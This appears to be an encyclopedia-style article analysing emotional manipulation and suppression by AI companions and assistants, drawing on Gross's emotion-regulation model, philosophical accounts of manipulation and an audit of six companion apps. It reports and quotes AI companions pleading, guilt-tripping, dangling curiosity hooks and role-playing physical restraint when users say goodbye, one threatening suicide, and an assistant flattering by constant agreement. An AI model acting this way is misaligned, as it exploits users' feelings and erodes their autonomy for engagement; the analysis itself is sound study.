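# Emotional manipulation and emotional suppression by AI companions

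## AI companions, assistants and the regulation of feelings

An AI companion is a conversational AI product sold for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. An assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general-purpose product that people use to write, code and look things up, and many also talk to it about their troubles. Both change how their users feel. Two concerns about this have developed in parallel: emotional manipulation, where a product influences a user's feelings in a way that wrongs the user, and emotional suppression, where a product quiets feelings that the user may have had good reason to keep.

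*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) opens with a short exchange. A user writes, "It's time for me to head out", and the companion replies, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Another example in the paper is more pleading: "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." Such replies make a user who was about to leave feel curious about what comes next or guilty about going.

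An assistant can also suppress a strong feeling that the user brings to the conversation. In an invented example, a user writes, half in capitals, that her manager has just presented her report to the directors as his own work, and the assistant's reply begins, "Stop. Take a breath." The quoted phrase comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced a ChatGPT update that cut back on such lines.

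Users might welcome either kind of influence. Someone about to leave may enjoy hearing one more thing from the companion, and someone furious may be glad to be calmed down before she sends an email she would regret.

### What the products are and how they earn money

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, distinguishes companions from assistants by their empathetic rather than neutral replies, their lack of a particular task to finish, and their makers' aim of building long-term bonds. The contrast in tone seems overstated. OpenAI's announcement includes an older ChatGPT model's answer to a user who asked why they could not find love in San Francisco, which opens by assuring the user "you're not broken". The purpose for which a company sells a product is a safer basis for the distinction than how warm the product sounds.

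Some companion apps, such as Replika, offer one companion that the user gets to know over time. Others, including Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, offer catalogues of characters, and PolyBuzz advertises more than 20 million of them. The apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Of the six apps that De Freitas and colleagues examined, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and all but Flourish sold premium extras. Flourish is a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit.

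The value of a longer session depends on how an app makes money. An app funded by advertising can show more ads, and one that sells extras gets more chances to sell them. Under a flat monthly subscription, an extra hour of conversation brings in no extra fee and uses computing power that the company pays for, so the company mainly needs the user to renew. Companion apps have trouble keeping customers, which gives the companies a reason to care about each time a user says goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues describe sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but high long-run churn, meaning that many customers eventually leave.

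The link between time spent and revenue is looser for assistants than for companions. Their makers sell subscriptions to individuals and access to businesses, and a subscriber may be satisfied with one good answer. Still, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that companies have strong incentives to optimise for time spent, message volume and return visits. Pillay, in *‘We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands’*, describes AI companies exploring advertising, which would tighten the link. An assistant's tone can also cost its maker money directly. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, some users cancelled their subscriptions over ChatGPT's therapy-like manner.

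### How many people use AI for companionship or support

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) give one of the more careful estimates of how many people use AI for companionship or support, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Before a month-long trial in the United Kingdom, they asked their 2,028 participants, a sample that matched the census, what they had used AI for in the past year. A third (33%) had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of that third, 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5% a dedicated companion product. The paper does not state the base of these two shares, but it is presumably that third, since only 33% of participants had used AI for these purposes at all. If so, about 22% of UK adults had used an assistant this way and fewer than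 2% a companion app. People who sign up for a month of conversations with AI may be keener on it than other adults, so the 33% total may be somewhat high.

American estimates are similar, though each measures something slightly different. Shi and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey in which around 25% of AI users had turned to it for emotional support. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts the share of adult internet users whose use of AI is significantly emotional or social at 27%. Pillay gives a much higher figure, with two-thirds of regular AI users turning to it at least once a month, but this includes advice on sensitive personal issues as well as emotional support, and it excludes occasional users.

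About 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support, according to the companies' own reports, summarised by Shi and colleagues. The share of people who use assistants for emotional support is far larger. Both figures can be true, since someone who confides in an assistant once a month may ask it about spreadsheets every day.

The number of people who might confide in an AI keeps growing. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in May 2026 that 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind all these products, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The Pew Research Center's figure is lower, with 49% of adults using chatbots, up from 33% two years before, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Because the two surveys differ by 16 points on general use, differences of a few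 points on emotional use should not carry much weight.

De Freitas reports that, among companion apps, XiaoIce has more than 660 million users, Character.AI has 28 million active users, Chai has 4 million and Replika has 2.5 million. The XiaoIce total may include people who tried the product only once, so it is not comparable with a count of active users.

Younger people are more likely to use AI for companionship or support. In the UK sample, each additional year of age multiplied the odds of having done so by 0.98, so a 60-year-old's odds were a little under half those of a 20-year-old. Heavy use of AI mattered more than age, with heavy users eleven times as likely as others to have used it this way.

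The usual source on teenagers is a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 that Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, ran in April and May 2025. De Freitas reports that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% did so daily. Only 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support, so the 72% should be interpreted cautiously, but a third had at some point taken a serious matter to an AI companion instead of a person.

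People who use AI do not necessarily approve of it. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help the people who use them for social and mental health support.

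Many people confide in AI assistants that are sold for other purposes, and Shi and colleagues argue that most of them do not set out to. A worker asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about the colleague, or a patient drafting questions for a doctor reveals how frightened she is. The assistant responds to the feeling as well as the task, and the conversation shifts towards emotional support. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) examined Reddit discussions and found that posters valued an assistant because it is always available, allows anonymity, does not judge and cannot feel burdened. People who post about AI on Reddit are hardly typical users, but none of these attractions is peculiar to them.

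### Gross's process model of emotion regulation

Psychologists' standard account of how feelings change, emotion regulation, fits conversations with AI companions well. In *Emotion regulation*, Gross (2002) defines it as whatever people do to influence which emotions they have, when they have them, and how they feel and show them. This includes strengthening feelings as well as weakening them, and much of it happens without conscious awareness.

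In this account, an emotion begins with an event that matters to the person (the situation). The person notices some part of it (attention), interprets it (appraisal), and responds in body, feeling and behaviour. The response then changes the situation, and the sequence starts again. *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* gives the example of an employee who apologises when her boss criticises her. The boss softens, and she now faces a different situation. In Gross's process model, a person can also intervene at any point in the sequence, and the possible interventions fall into five families according to when they take effect.

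The user whose manager passed off her report as his own has another meeting with him on Thursday. She could stay away, which Gross calls situation selection. Or she could go but change what happens there, perhaps by bringing a colleague who knows who wrote the report or by asking for authorship to go on the agenda, which Gross calls situation modification. Selection often means giving up one benefit for another. In Gross's example, a shy person who avoids company feels less anxious at once but grows isolated over the years. If the user skipped every meeting with her manager, she would be calmer but absent whenever he presented her work.

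Suppose she goes, and the manager starts on the same slides. She can concentrate on her notes, count the ceiling tiles, or stare at the title page where her name should be. All three are attentional deployment, even though the last will make her angrier. Going over a grievance repeatedly is also attentional deployment.

The fourth family, cognitive change, changes what the event means to her. Its best-known form is reappraisal, in which a person changes a feeling by changing how she interprets the situation. Her anger would probably ease if she decided that the manager was rushed and forgot to credit her, but it would grow if she remembered that he did the same to two other people last year. Gross notes that cognitive change can magnify an emotion or turn it into another one, as when anger at a bully becomes pity. The model includes no test of whether an interpretation is true, so reappraisal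 can replace an accurate interpretation as well as correct a mistaken one.

These four families are used before the emotional response is fully under way, and the fifth, response modulation, is used after. By now her heart is pounding. She can calm her body by breathing slowly or taking a beta blocker. Or she can keep her face still and her voice level while remaining just as furious. Psychologists call this expressive suppression, which means hiding the outward signs of a feeling one still has.

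The term is narrower than the everyday sense of "suppressing" an emotion. Reviewing laboratory research, none of which involved chatbots, Gross concludes that reappraisal reduces both the feeling and its expression without impairing memory. Suppression reduces the expression but leaves negative feelings such as disgust or sadness as strong as they were, though it does weaken positive feelings such as amusement. It also impairs memory and raises bodily arousal in both the person suppressing and the person they are talking to.

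The model makes the two opening replies easier to classify. "Please don't leave" modifies the situation, because the user now faces someone in apparent distress, and it invites the user to see closing the app as abandoning somebody. "One more thing" works on attention. "Take a breath" is response modulation aimed at the body, and it does nothing about the manager or the report. If the furious user then writes more politely, the reply may have lowered the intensity of her anger, or she may be just as angry and have stopped showing it, which would be expressive suppression. She could type the same words in both cases, so a chat log alone is not enough to tell which happened.

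### Regulation by other people and by software

So far the employee has been managing her own feelings, but people seldom do this entirely alone. *Emotion Regulation* (McRae and Gross, 2020) defines emotion regulation as attempts to influence emotions "in ourselves or others". A friend might tell her to skip Thursday's meeting and come for a drink. A therapist might ask what she thinks the manager intended. Each is using one of Gross's five families of strategies on her behalf.

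Psychologists call this interpersonal emotion regulation. Niven and López-Pérez (2025), in *Interpersonal emotion regulation*, adopt three conditions for it from earlier work: there is a goal for how someone should feel, the regulation happens in live social interaction, and the other person's presence or actions are integral to it. Cheering up in pleasant company does not count if nobody intended it. The paper also distinguishes seeking such help from giving it, though one conversation usually contains both. Whoever gives help must judge whether the other person needs it, whether she would welcome it, which approach suits her, and whether it is working. A friend can judge this from her facial expression or silence, but an assistant in a text chat has only what she types.

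The first recorded program in something like this role was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

ELIZA had no goal for anyone's feelings, so under a strict reading of the three conditions, users did any regulating themselves. Some current systems do have such a goal because their developers write it in. *ER-EDF* (2026), a framework for spoken dialogue, treats an empathic reply as a form of interpersonal regulation and calls for an explicit decision about how each reply should regulate the user's emotion. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test for AI companions, includes a score for emotion regulation that draws on Gross's model. A reply like "cheer up",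 given regardless of the user's state, gets the lowest score. The highest goes to replies that fit the user's state, are phrased as invitations, and change approach when the first one fails. The criterion applies only once the user has asked what to do, or has been properly heard and is ready to move on. Opening with "Stop. Take a breath." when someone has just begun to explain would do badly by that standard.

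Influencing another person's feelings is an ordinary part of friendship, therapy and family life, and is not wrong in itself. Gross says the same of the techniques, since the strategies that let doctors and nurses do their work can also help a torturer feel no distress at the victim's pain. Much depends on the motive of the person using them. Niven and López-Pérez report that regulating someone's emotions for that person's benefit tends to turn out well, even when it makes them feel worse for a while.

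They also point out that people generally say they prefer listening and validation, while approaches that address the cause of an emotion, such as advice or help in seeing the situation from another perspective, seem to be better at changing it. This matters for any product whose maker tunes it to please its users. The furious employee may give her highest rating to a reply agreeing that the manager is a thief, but benefit more from being asked whether the directors know who wrote the report.

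## When emotional influence counts as manipulation

Influencing someone's feelings is not wrong in itself, so calling an AI companion manipulative requires further argument. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates two questions that people conflate in everyday talk: which influences are manipulative, and why manipulation is wrong when it is. Some philosophers use "manipulation" neutrally, so that a manipulative message can be harmless. But "emotional manipulation" is a criticism, so anyone who accuses a companion of it has to answer both questions.

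### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Suppose a user tells her companion that she is going to bed, and the company would prefer her to stay. The app could try to persuade her by mentioning the job application she wanted to finish before midnight. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses "persuasion" only for open appeals to someone's ability to deliberate, through an argument or an incentive that she can refuse. It defines coercion as removing every acceptable alternative. A threat to delete two years of conversations might do that to a user who treasures them, though she would still know what was happening and why she gave in.

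Deception means causing a false belief, for instance by telling a user that a friend is about to join the chat when nobody is. Manipulators often deceive, but Susser and colleagues point out that they can also use true statements. For example, someone losing an argument with a partner might casually mention last week's quarrel, knowing the partner still feels guilty about it.

Nudging is harder to separate from manipulation. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who coined the term, define a nudge as any way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do without forbidding options or significantly changing their economic incentives. A notice that it is past midnight would nudge a user towards bed, and a large "keep chatting" button beside a tiny "end" button would nudge them to stay. Susser and colleagues count a nudge as manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in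 how people decide. By that test the midnight notice is not manipulative, because it is in plain view and exploits no such weakness.

An AI companion has to reply to a goodbye somehow, but that does not excuse a manipulative reply. Defenders of nudges often argue that some arrangement is unavoidable, because a cafeteria must put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the limit of this argument with a man on a packed subway train. He cannot help bumping into people, but that does not excuse him for deliberately knocking a rival for a job out of the door.

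### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. It affects someone's decisions without her awareness, or it undermines assumptions she can usually rely on, so that she could not easily become aware of it. In their example, a graphic warning on a cigarette packet is not normally hidden influence, because a smoker can understand what the picture is for without knowing the psychology of disgust. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warnings, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would be hidden. In policy writing, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal "without their full awareness or understanding".

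This account explains why people feel like puppets when they discover that someone has manipulated them. It also excludes open guilt trips, which most people consider a standard example of manipulation. Susser and colleagues accept that result. They argue that someone who knows another person is making her feel guilty either cannot resist, which makes it coercion, or can resist but doesn't, which means she has acted on a bad reason.

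Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that this makes the manipulator's conduct depend on the victim's alertness. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the salesman has still done what he would have done to a more gullible buyer. Susser and colleagues have a partial answer in what they call "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. That covers the salesman's failed attempt but not the open guilt trip.

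*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the account in Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) as the most influential. Noggle holds that a person's beliefs should be true and relevant, her desires should follow what she thinks she has most reason to do, and her emotions should fit her situation. On his account, a manipulator tries to move one of these away from what the manipulator thinks it should be.

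An emotion can be unfitting because it rests on a false belief, as Othello's jealousy does, or because it gives a fact too much weight. In Noggle's example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where they eat, and on Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks. Gretel already knew what he wanted, so she learns nothing from his sulking, but it gives his preference more weight in her decision than their agreement allows.

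Noggle judges whether influence is manipulative by the influencer's own view of what response would be fitting. A speaker who describes starving children vividly, to produce the sadness he thinks their suffering deserves, is therefore not manipulating his audience. A sulking child is not being manipulative either if he sincerely believes that his disappointment matters that much. Noggle adds that sincere influence can still be wrong for other reasons, such as selfishness.

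Other philosophers have treated manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1986 book by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King in which a patient agrees to take a drug because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. The doctor has not convinced him, and he could say no, but it would be awkward. This view explains nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail well, but it explains little about quiet trickery. Most of its supporters claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

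Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator tries to get a person to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method used reveals any reasons the person may have for it. The manipulator need not hide anything or wish to mislead. In Klenk's example, Zaire, an expert in online advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly why they appear, but still starts to doubt her decision not to have children.

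The drawback of this account is that it counts many ordinary sales as manipulation, as well as cases where parents use whatever works to get a small child to do something. Klenk accepts this because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition, so calling a message manipulative in his sense does not settle whether it is wrong.

### Five cases

The accounts disagree about particular messages. De Freitas and colleagues found two examples in goodbyes on companion apps: "I exist solely for you" and "before you go, I want to say one more thing". In another case, an assistant tells a man having a panic attack that it will pass, as his many earlier ones did, and asks him to breathe out slowly. In a fourth, a user scripts a possessive boyfriend who sulks when she mentions her friends and objects when she says goodnight. In the last, a warm assistant always agrees with its user. When an employee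 calls her manager a thief for presenting her report as his own, the assistant agrees, but it would have agreed just as warmly if the manager had written the report himself.

| Case | Hidden influence | Unfitting emotion | Pressure | Carelessness about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I exist solely for you" | Only if the user misjudges why the message is there | Yes, if the maker believes the companion has no such need | Yes | Yes, if the maker keeps it only because it holds users |
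| "One more thing" | Probably, if it is a hook | Yes, if there is nothing worth hearing | Slight | Yes, on the same condition |
| Reassurance during a panic attack | No | No | No | Possibly, but harmless |
| Possessive partner the user scripted | No, while it follows her script | No, while it follows her script | Within the story only | No, while it serves her purpose |
| Assistant that always agrees | Yes, if the maker means her to take agreement for honest judgement | Only if someone means to mislead her | No | Yes |

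The panic attack is the easiest case. The man's fear exceeds the danger, so in Noggle's terms the reassurance brings his fear closer to what the situation warrants, and he can see what the breathing is for. On Klenk's account, the breathing exercise oddly counts as manipulative if the assistant's maker chose it only because it works, with no interest in whether the man grasps a reason to be calm, though nobody would object to it. Reminding him that earlier attacks passed does give him a reason. All of this assumes that the reassurance is well founded. A man with chest pain and no history of panic attacks may need an ambulance, and an assistant could not justify promising him that he was fine.

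The hidden-influence account treats the plea differently from the other accounts. A user who reads "Please don't leave" can see that it appeals to her sympathy, but she may not know why the message is there. If she thinks it spontaneously expresses the character's feelings, when the company keeps it because it lengthens sessions, she is in a similar position to the smokers who saw warnings paid for by the alcohol industry.

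Susser and colleagues describe a close parallel at Uber. Drivers who tried to log off could receive messages asking whether they were sure, or telling them they were $10 short of earning $330. The drivers could read the message and probably guessed that Uber wanted them to keep driving. They were less likely to notice that $330 was arbitrary and that people tend to chase a goal once someone sets it. "One more thing" works on the user in much the same way, by making her curious about something that seems to take only a moment to find out.

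Noggle and Klenk differ on whether constant agreement is manipulation. The assistant's maker may not want the employee to be angrier than she has reason to be, and often she won't be. Noggle finds no manipulation if nobody intends to lead her astray. Klenk finds a clear case of it, because her reasons made no difference to the reply. Klenk's verdict is more useful here because the employee wants to know whether she is right about her manager, and she can't learn that from agreement she would have received anyway.

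### The argument against pleading companions

We can judge a particular message even if philosophers never agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Anne Barnhill's suggestion that we identify the feature of an influence that leads people to call it manipulative, then ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. The charge against an AI companion that pleads with a departing user can be stated in four premises.

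1. The companion expresses a need that it gives the user no good reason to believe it has.
2. Guilt or care for the companion moves the user to stay.
3. The message is there, or the company keeps it, because it holds users.
4. Influence of that kind is manipulative.

If all four are true, the plea manipulates the users who stay because of it. The argument does not cover "one more thing", which expresses no need. The complaint about that message would have to be that it tempts a user who has decided to go to bed, by giving her a desire strong enough to override her judgement. That complaint is much weaker if the companion does have something worth hearing.

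Pleas from current AI companions give users little reason to believe that the AI has the need it expresses. In one of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot wrote "Please don't leave, I need you!" because the researchers had assigned that sentence to that group of participants. In the commercial apps they tested, pleas appeared after only four exchanges in a new conversation. Whether AI systems have feelings is unsettled, but a sentence that a company can make any character produce is poor evidence of a need. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes the related point that, whatever status people decide AI has, the promise of relieving loneliness can become part of a dark pattern, a design that steers users against their own intentions.

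The evidence is weakest for the claim that people stay out of guilt or care. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants whether they had felt guilty or wanted to apologise to the chatbot, and guilt did not explain why people stayed after any of the messages. Participants had known the chatbot for only fifteen minutes, and the researchers had doubted beforehand that this was long enough to produce much guilt. Of the people who wrote back after "I exist solely for you", 54% replied politely. This suggests that they treated the chatbot as someone it would be rude to walk out on, though politeness is weaker than care.

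Guilt could matter more in long relationships. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25. They found that some companions claimed to need the user's care, and that one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. A user who half believed such a threat would find it hard to leave without worrying. The study shows that such messages occur, but it can't show how often they keep people from leaving, because it had only 16 participants, some of them recruited from people who had posted about their companions online.

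If the user feels no guilt and closes the app, the plea has failed. Susser and colleagues would say that nobody manipulated her, since they count influence as manipulation only if it succeeds. Noggle and Klenk judge the attempt, so for them the company may still have acted manipulatively.

The remaining step is the inference from "influence of that kind" to "manipulative". Noggle's account supports this step if the company believes the companion has no need, because guilt would then be unfitting given what the company believes. The pressure account supports it because the plea makes leaving unpleasant. Klenk's account supports it if the company keeps the plea for its effect on session length. Susser and colleagues' account supports it only if the user misunderstands why the message is there.

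Klenk's definition of manipulation is morally neutral, so what makes manipulation wrong needs a separate explanation. Noggle offers one that fits AI companions particularly well. He argues that friendship, and any relationship built on trust and concern for the other person's interests, involves an implicit agreement not to manipulate. A company that sells its product as a friend invites the user to rely on that agreement, so she has more reason to complain if the product manipulates her than she would if a stranger on a sales call used the same tactic.

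### Software and intention

Strict accounts of manipulation require intent. Noggle requires an intention to lead someone astray, and Susser and colleagues require that someone intend the influence to be hidden. A language model may have no intentions at all. On these accounts, that would undermine the premise that the message is there because it keeps users engaged, since the message could have that effect without the model intending it.

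One reply attributes the intention to the company. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) argues that philosophers have treated AI companionship as a relationship between only the user and the AI, although a provider controls the AI. The paper describes a provider that changed how its AI presented itself across millions of ongoing interactions without notice, so users returned to companions they had known for months or years and found a different entity. A company with that much control over a companion can be held responsible for its pleas, much as a shop is responsible for the script it gives its sales staff.

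How much blame the company deserves depends on how the plea arose. A developer may have instructed the model to discourage goodbyes, training that rewarded long conversations may have produced the pleas without anyone asking for them, or the model may have picked them up from romantic fiction without anyone at the company checking. Only the instruction clearly shows the kind of intention Noggle has in mind. But a company that learns the pleas keep users from leaving, and leaves them in for that reason, has also made a choice, which is why the premise includes messages that the company keeps.

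The public evidence that companies deliberately designed their companions to plead with users to stay is circumstantial. The companies have a commercial motive, and De Freitas and colleagues found that Flourish, the wellness app, produced no manipulative replies to 200 farewells. This shows that a company can build a companion without such pleas, but the pleas in other companies' apps could still be unintentional.

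A different reply weakens the requirement of intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Marcia Baron's view that someone can manipulate by aiming to get her way and being reckless about how she does it. It also describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, which looks like manipulation even though Joan does not consciously intend it.

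The encyclopedia then considers an algorithm that tries many versions of an interface and keeps whichever holds people's attention. Such an algorithm could easily arrive at methods that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would not require intention in such cases, and others prefer to use "manipulation" in a looser sense. Another approach is to ask whether the designer took enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour. This approach suits AI companions best, because a company can test its product before release by sending it a few hundred goodbye messages and reading the replies.

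Klenk's account also provides a practical test. He asks whether the designers of the meditation app Headspace chose its notifications to show users reasons to meditate or simply to increase engagement. For the plea, the equivalent question is whether the company would keep it if it had no effect on how long people stayed. This is a factual question, though the evidence is probably in the company's internal tests.

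Klenk also asks whether machines can influence people without manipulating them, given that most machines cannot understand what a reason is. This doubt was more plausible in 2021 than it is now, when assistants routinely set out the reasons for and against a decision. The remaining question is whether developers train them to give those reasons even when a worse reply would keep the user talking longer.

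### Fiction

Many users treat a companion as a character in a story, and people don't accuse a playwright of manipulation for making the audience cry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives emotion in drama and trickery in games as cases where the usual presumption against manipulation does not apply at all. If the companion's plea is fiction, the companion is not really claiming to need anything, which challenges the premise about the expressed need. The objection also challenges the final premise, because fiction is meant to move people.

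The objection is persuasive in the case of the scripted boyfriend. His jealousy is part of a story that the user wrote and can rewrite, and she may want to feel guilty because she enjoys it, as people enjoy fear in a horror film. It would be strange to call the product manipulative for following her instructions.

But unlike a line in a play, the plea addresses the user herself and concerns what she does outside the story. When an actor begs another character to stay, the audience's plans don't change. A user who reads "Please don't leave" as she is about to close the app and go to sleep may stay another half hour, which benefits the company.

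A companion playing a scripted boyfriend can also become manipulative. "You're not going anywhere" is part of the scene while the user is playing along, but once she writes that she really does have to be up at six, the role-play no longer justifies refusing to let her go. A well-designed companion would then drop the character or have him say goodnight.

The fiction defence is stronger for "One more thing" than for the plea. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers to keep people reading, and readers mostly enjoy it. A cliffhanger is fair when the next chapter exists and resolves it. The comparison fails if the companion has nothing to add and comes up with something only after the user responds.

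### Knowledge and consent

Users generally know that a companion is an AI, and they chose to download it. This seems to remove any false belief about the companion's needs, and under the hidden-influence account it may also remove the manipulation. But users can know that the companion is software without knowing why a particular message appeared, and knowing it is software does not reliably prevent an emotional response. Klenk's Zaire understood the advertisements better than almost anyone, and they still affected her. The participants who answered the plea politely also knew they were talking to a chatbot.

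A user who chooses an affectionate or even possessive character has consented to its company, but not to being kept from leaving. She withdraws from the conversation by saying goodbye, so treating her earlier choice as permission to override the goodbye would leave her no way to withdraw. Providers can also change the product freely, so her choice of character may not describe what she is using a year later.

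A user who answers "fine, I'll stay" after a companion's plea is responding to pressure, so her consent cannot show that the pressure was acceptable. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, as the encyclopedia notes.

A user could agree in advance to let an assistant try to keep her in a conversation. For example, she might ask it to object if she tries to leave before finishing a breathing exercise she always abandons halfway. Her request specifies the behaviour and serves her own purpose, and she can cancel it. If a companion pleads with her to stay, her acceptance of its terms of service has none of these features.

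Emotional influence is more likely to count as manipulation when the user is a minor. A fourteen-year-old is less likely than an adult to ask what a company gains from a message, and may have little experience of relationships to compare it with. An Australian newspaper reported that a leaked Facebook document from 2017 described how the company could identify moments when teenagers as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook called the report misleading. Susser and colleagues consider this the clearest case of a manipulative practice among the three controversies they examine, because it would let advertisers reach each teenager at her weakest moment. Teenagers often describe such moments in chats with a companion, so it does not need to infer them from posts.

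Klenk suspects that it is often permissible for parents to influence young children without appealing to reasons, because the children cannot yet follow them. That permission applies to people responsible for the child's welfare, not to a company trying to lengthen a session. The younger the user, the less her agreement to a clingy character can justify.

A choice someone made on a calm day may not reflect what she can handle in a crisis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that emotional desperation makes people especially vulnerable to pressure, and a suicidal user whose companion says it cannot live without her has one more burden. But a crisis can also justify asking someone to stay in the conversation. If a user has taken an overdose and an ambulance is on its way, an assistant should urge her to keep talking. It can give the true reason, her safety, without inventing distress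 of its own.

### Benefit to the user

A lonely user might be glad that the companion talked her out of leaving. If she enjoys the next hour and sleeps better for it, the final premise looks too harsh, because it condemns something that did her good. (Whether companions do relieve loneliness is a question for experiments.)

Few philosophers think that influence can't be manipulative if it benefits the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the dispute over whether nudges manipulate people would otherwise have ended long ago, since nudges are meant to benefit them. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that online manipulation can damage people's economic interests but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy. If the companion reversed the user's decision to go to bed by making her feel guilty about a need it had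 given her no reason to believe in, it interfered with her control over her own evening, even if the evening went well.

Sarah Buss, whose argument the encyclopedia also sets out, doubts that autonomy matters this much. She argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that people who value their autonomy accept a fair amount of manipulation from each other, as in courtship, which would be dull without it. Buss is surely right about courtship, and her point counts against banning flirtation or charm from companions. It is a weaker defense of the plea. In a courtship, both people can be charmed or hurt, and each has to live with the consequences of the other's disappointment. A company that keeps a plea because it lengthens sessions takes no comparable risk with any one user.

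A large enough benefit can still outweigh the wrong of manipulating someone. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend probably acts rightly overall, though an honest way of helping her would have been better. Noggle similarly allows that manipulating someone for their own good may be permissible, depending on how important the good is and whether it could be achieved another way.

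Companions seldom meet that condition. De Freitas and colleagues found that enjoyment did not explain why people stayed after a manipulative farewell, so the extra minutes may be worth little to them. A companion can also relieve loneliness without making users feel guilty about leaving. In the same experiment, the control group's chatbot answered the farewell by wishing the user "a calm and peaceful day".

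## Guilt, curiosity and simulated need when a user tries to leave

Some users say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it. De Freitas and colleagues checked existing chat logs to see how many people do this before testing how companions respond. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), between 11% and 20% did, depending on the data set, and on some apps more than half did after longer conversations.

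A user's goodbye gives the company an opportunity, because the companion can send one more message before the user leaves. Saying goodbye can also be awkward. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that people may do it ten times before they leave, because they want to go but don't want to be rude.

### The audit of six companion apps

To see how companions use that last message, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pose as a user on PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell picked at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers repeated this 200 times per app, using a new conversation or account each time so that the app could not draw on an earlier chat. Two people then read the 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

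Flourish used none of the tactics. The other five apps responded to 374 of 1,000 goodbyes (37.4%) with at least one. The table's last column gives each tactic's share of those 1,000 goodbyes.

| Tactic, as the paper names it | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Share of all goodbyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 13% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 8% |
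| Emotional pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% | 7% |
| Fear of missing out | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% | 6% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and tells her she is not going | 13% | 5% |
| Ignoring the user's intent to exit | The companion carries on with the previous topic | 3% | 1% |

The third column adds up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics at once.

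The 37.4% includes some fairly mild replies. Many people would say "You're leaving already?" to a friend, who would take it as a compliment. It is also a natural response to someone who leaves after four messages, so the short conversations may have inflated this category, the most common one. Pleas, curiosity hooks and attempts to restrain the user are harder to excuse. Because the categories overlap, an exact count isn't possible, but the published shares imply that between 16% and 19% of goodbyes received at least one of those three.

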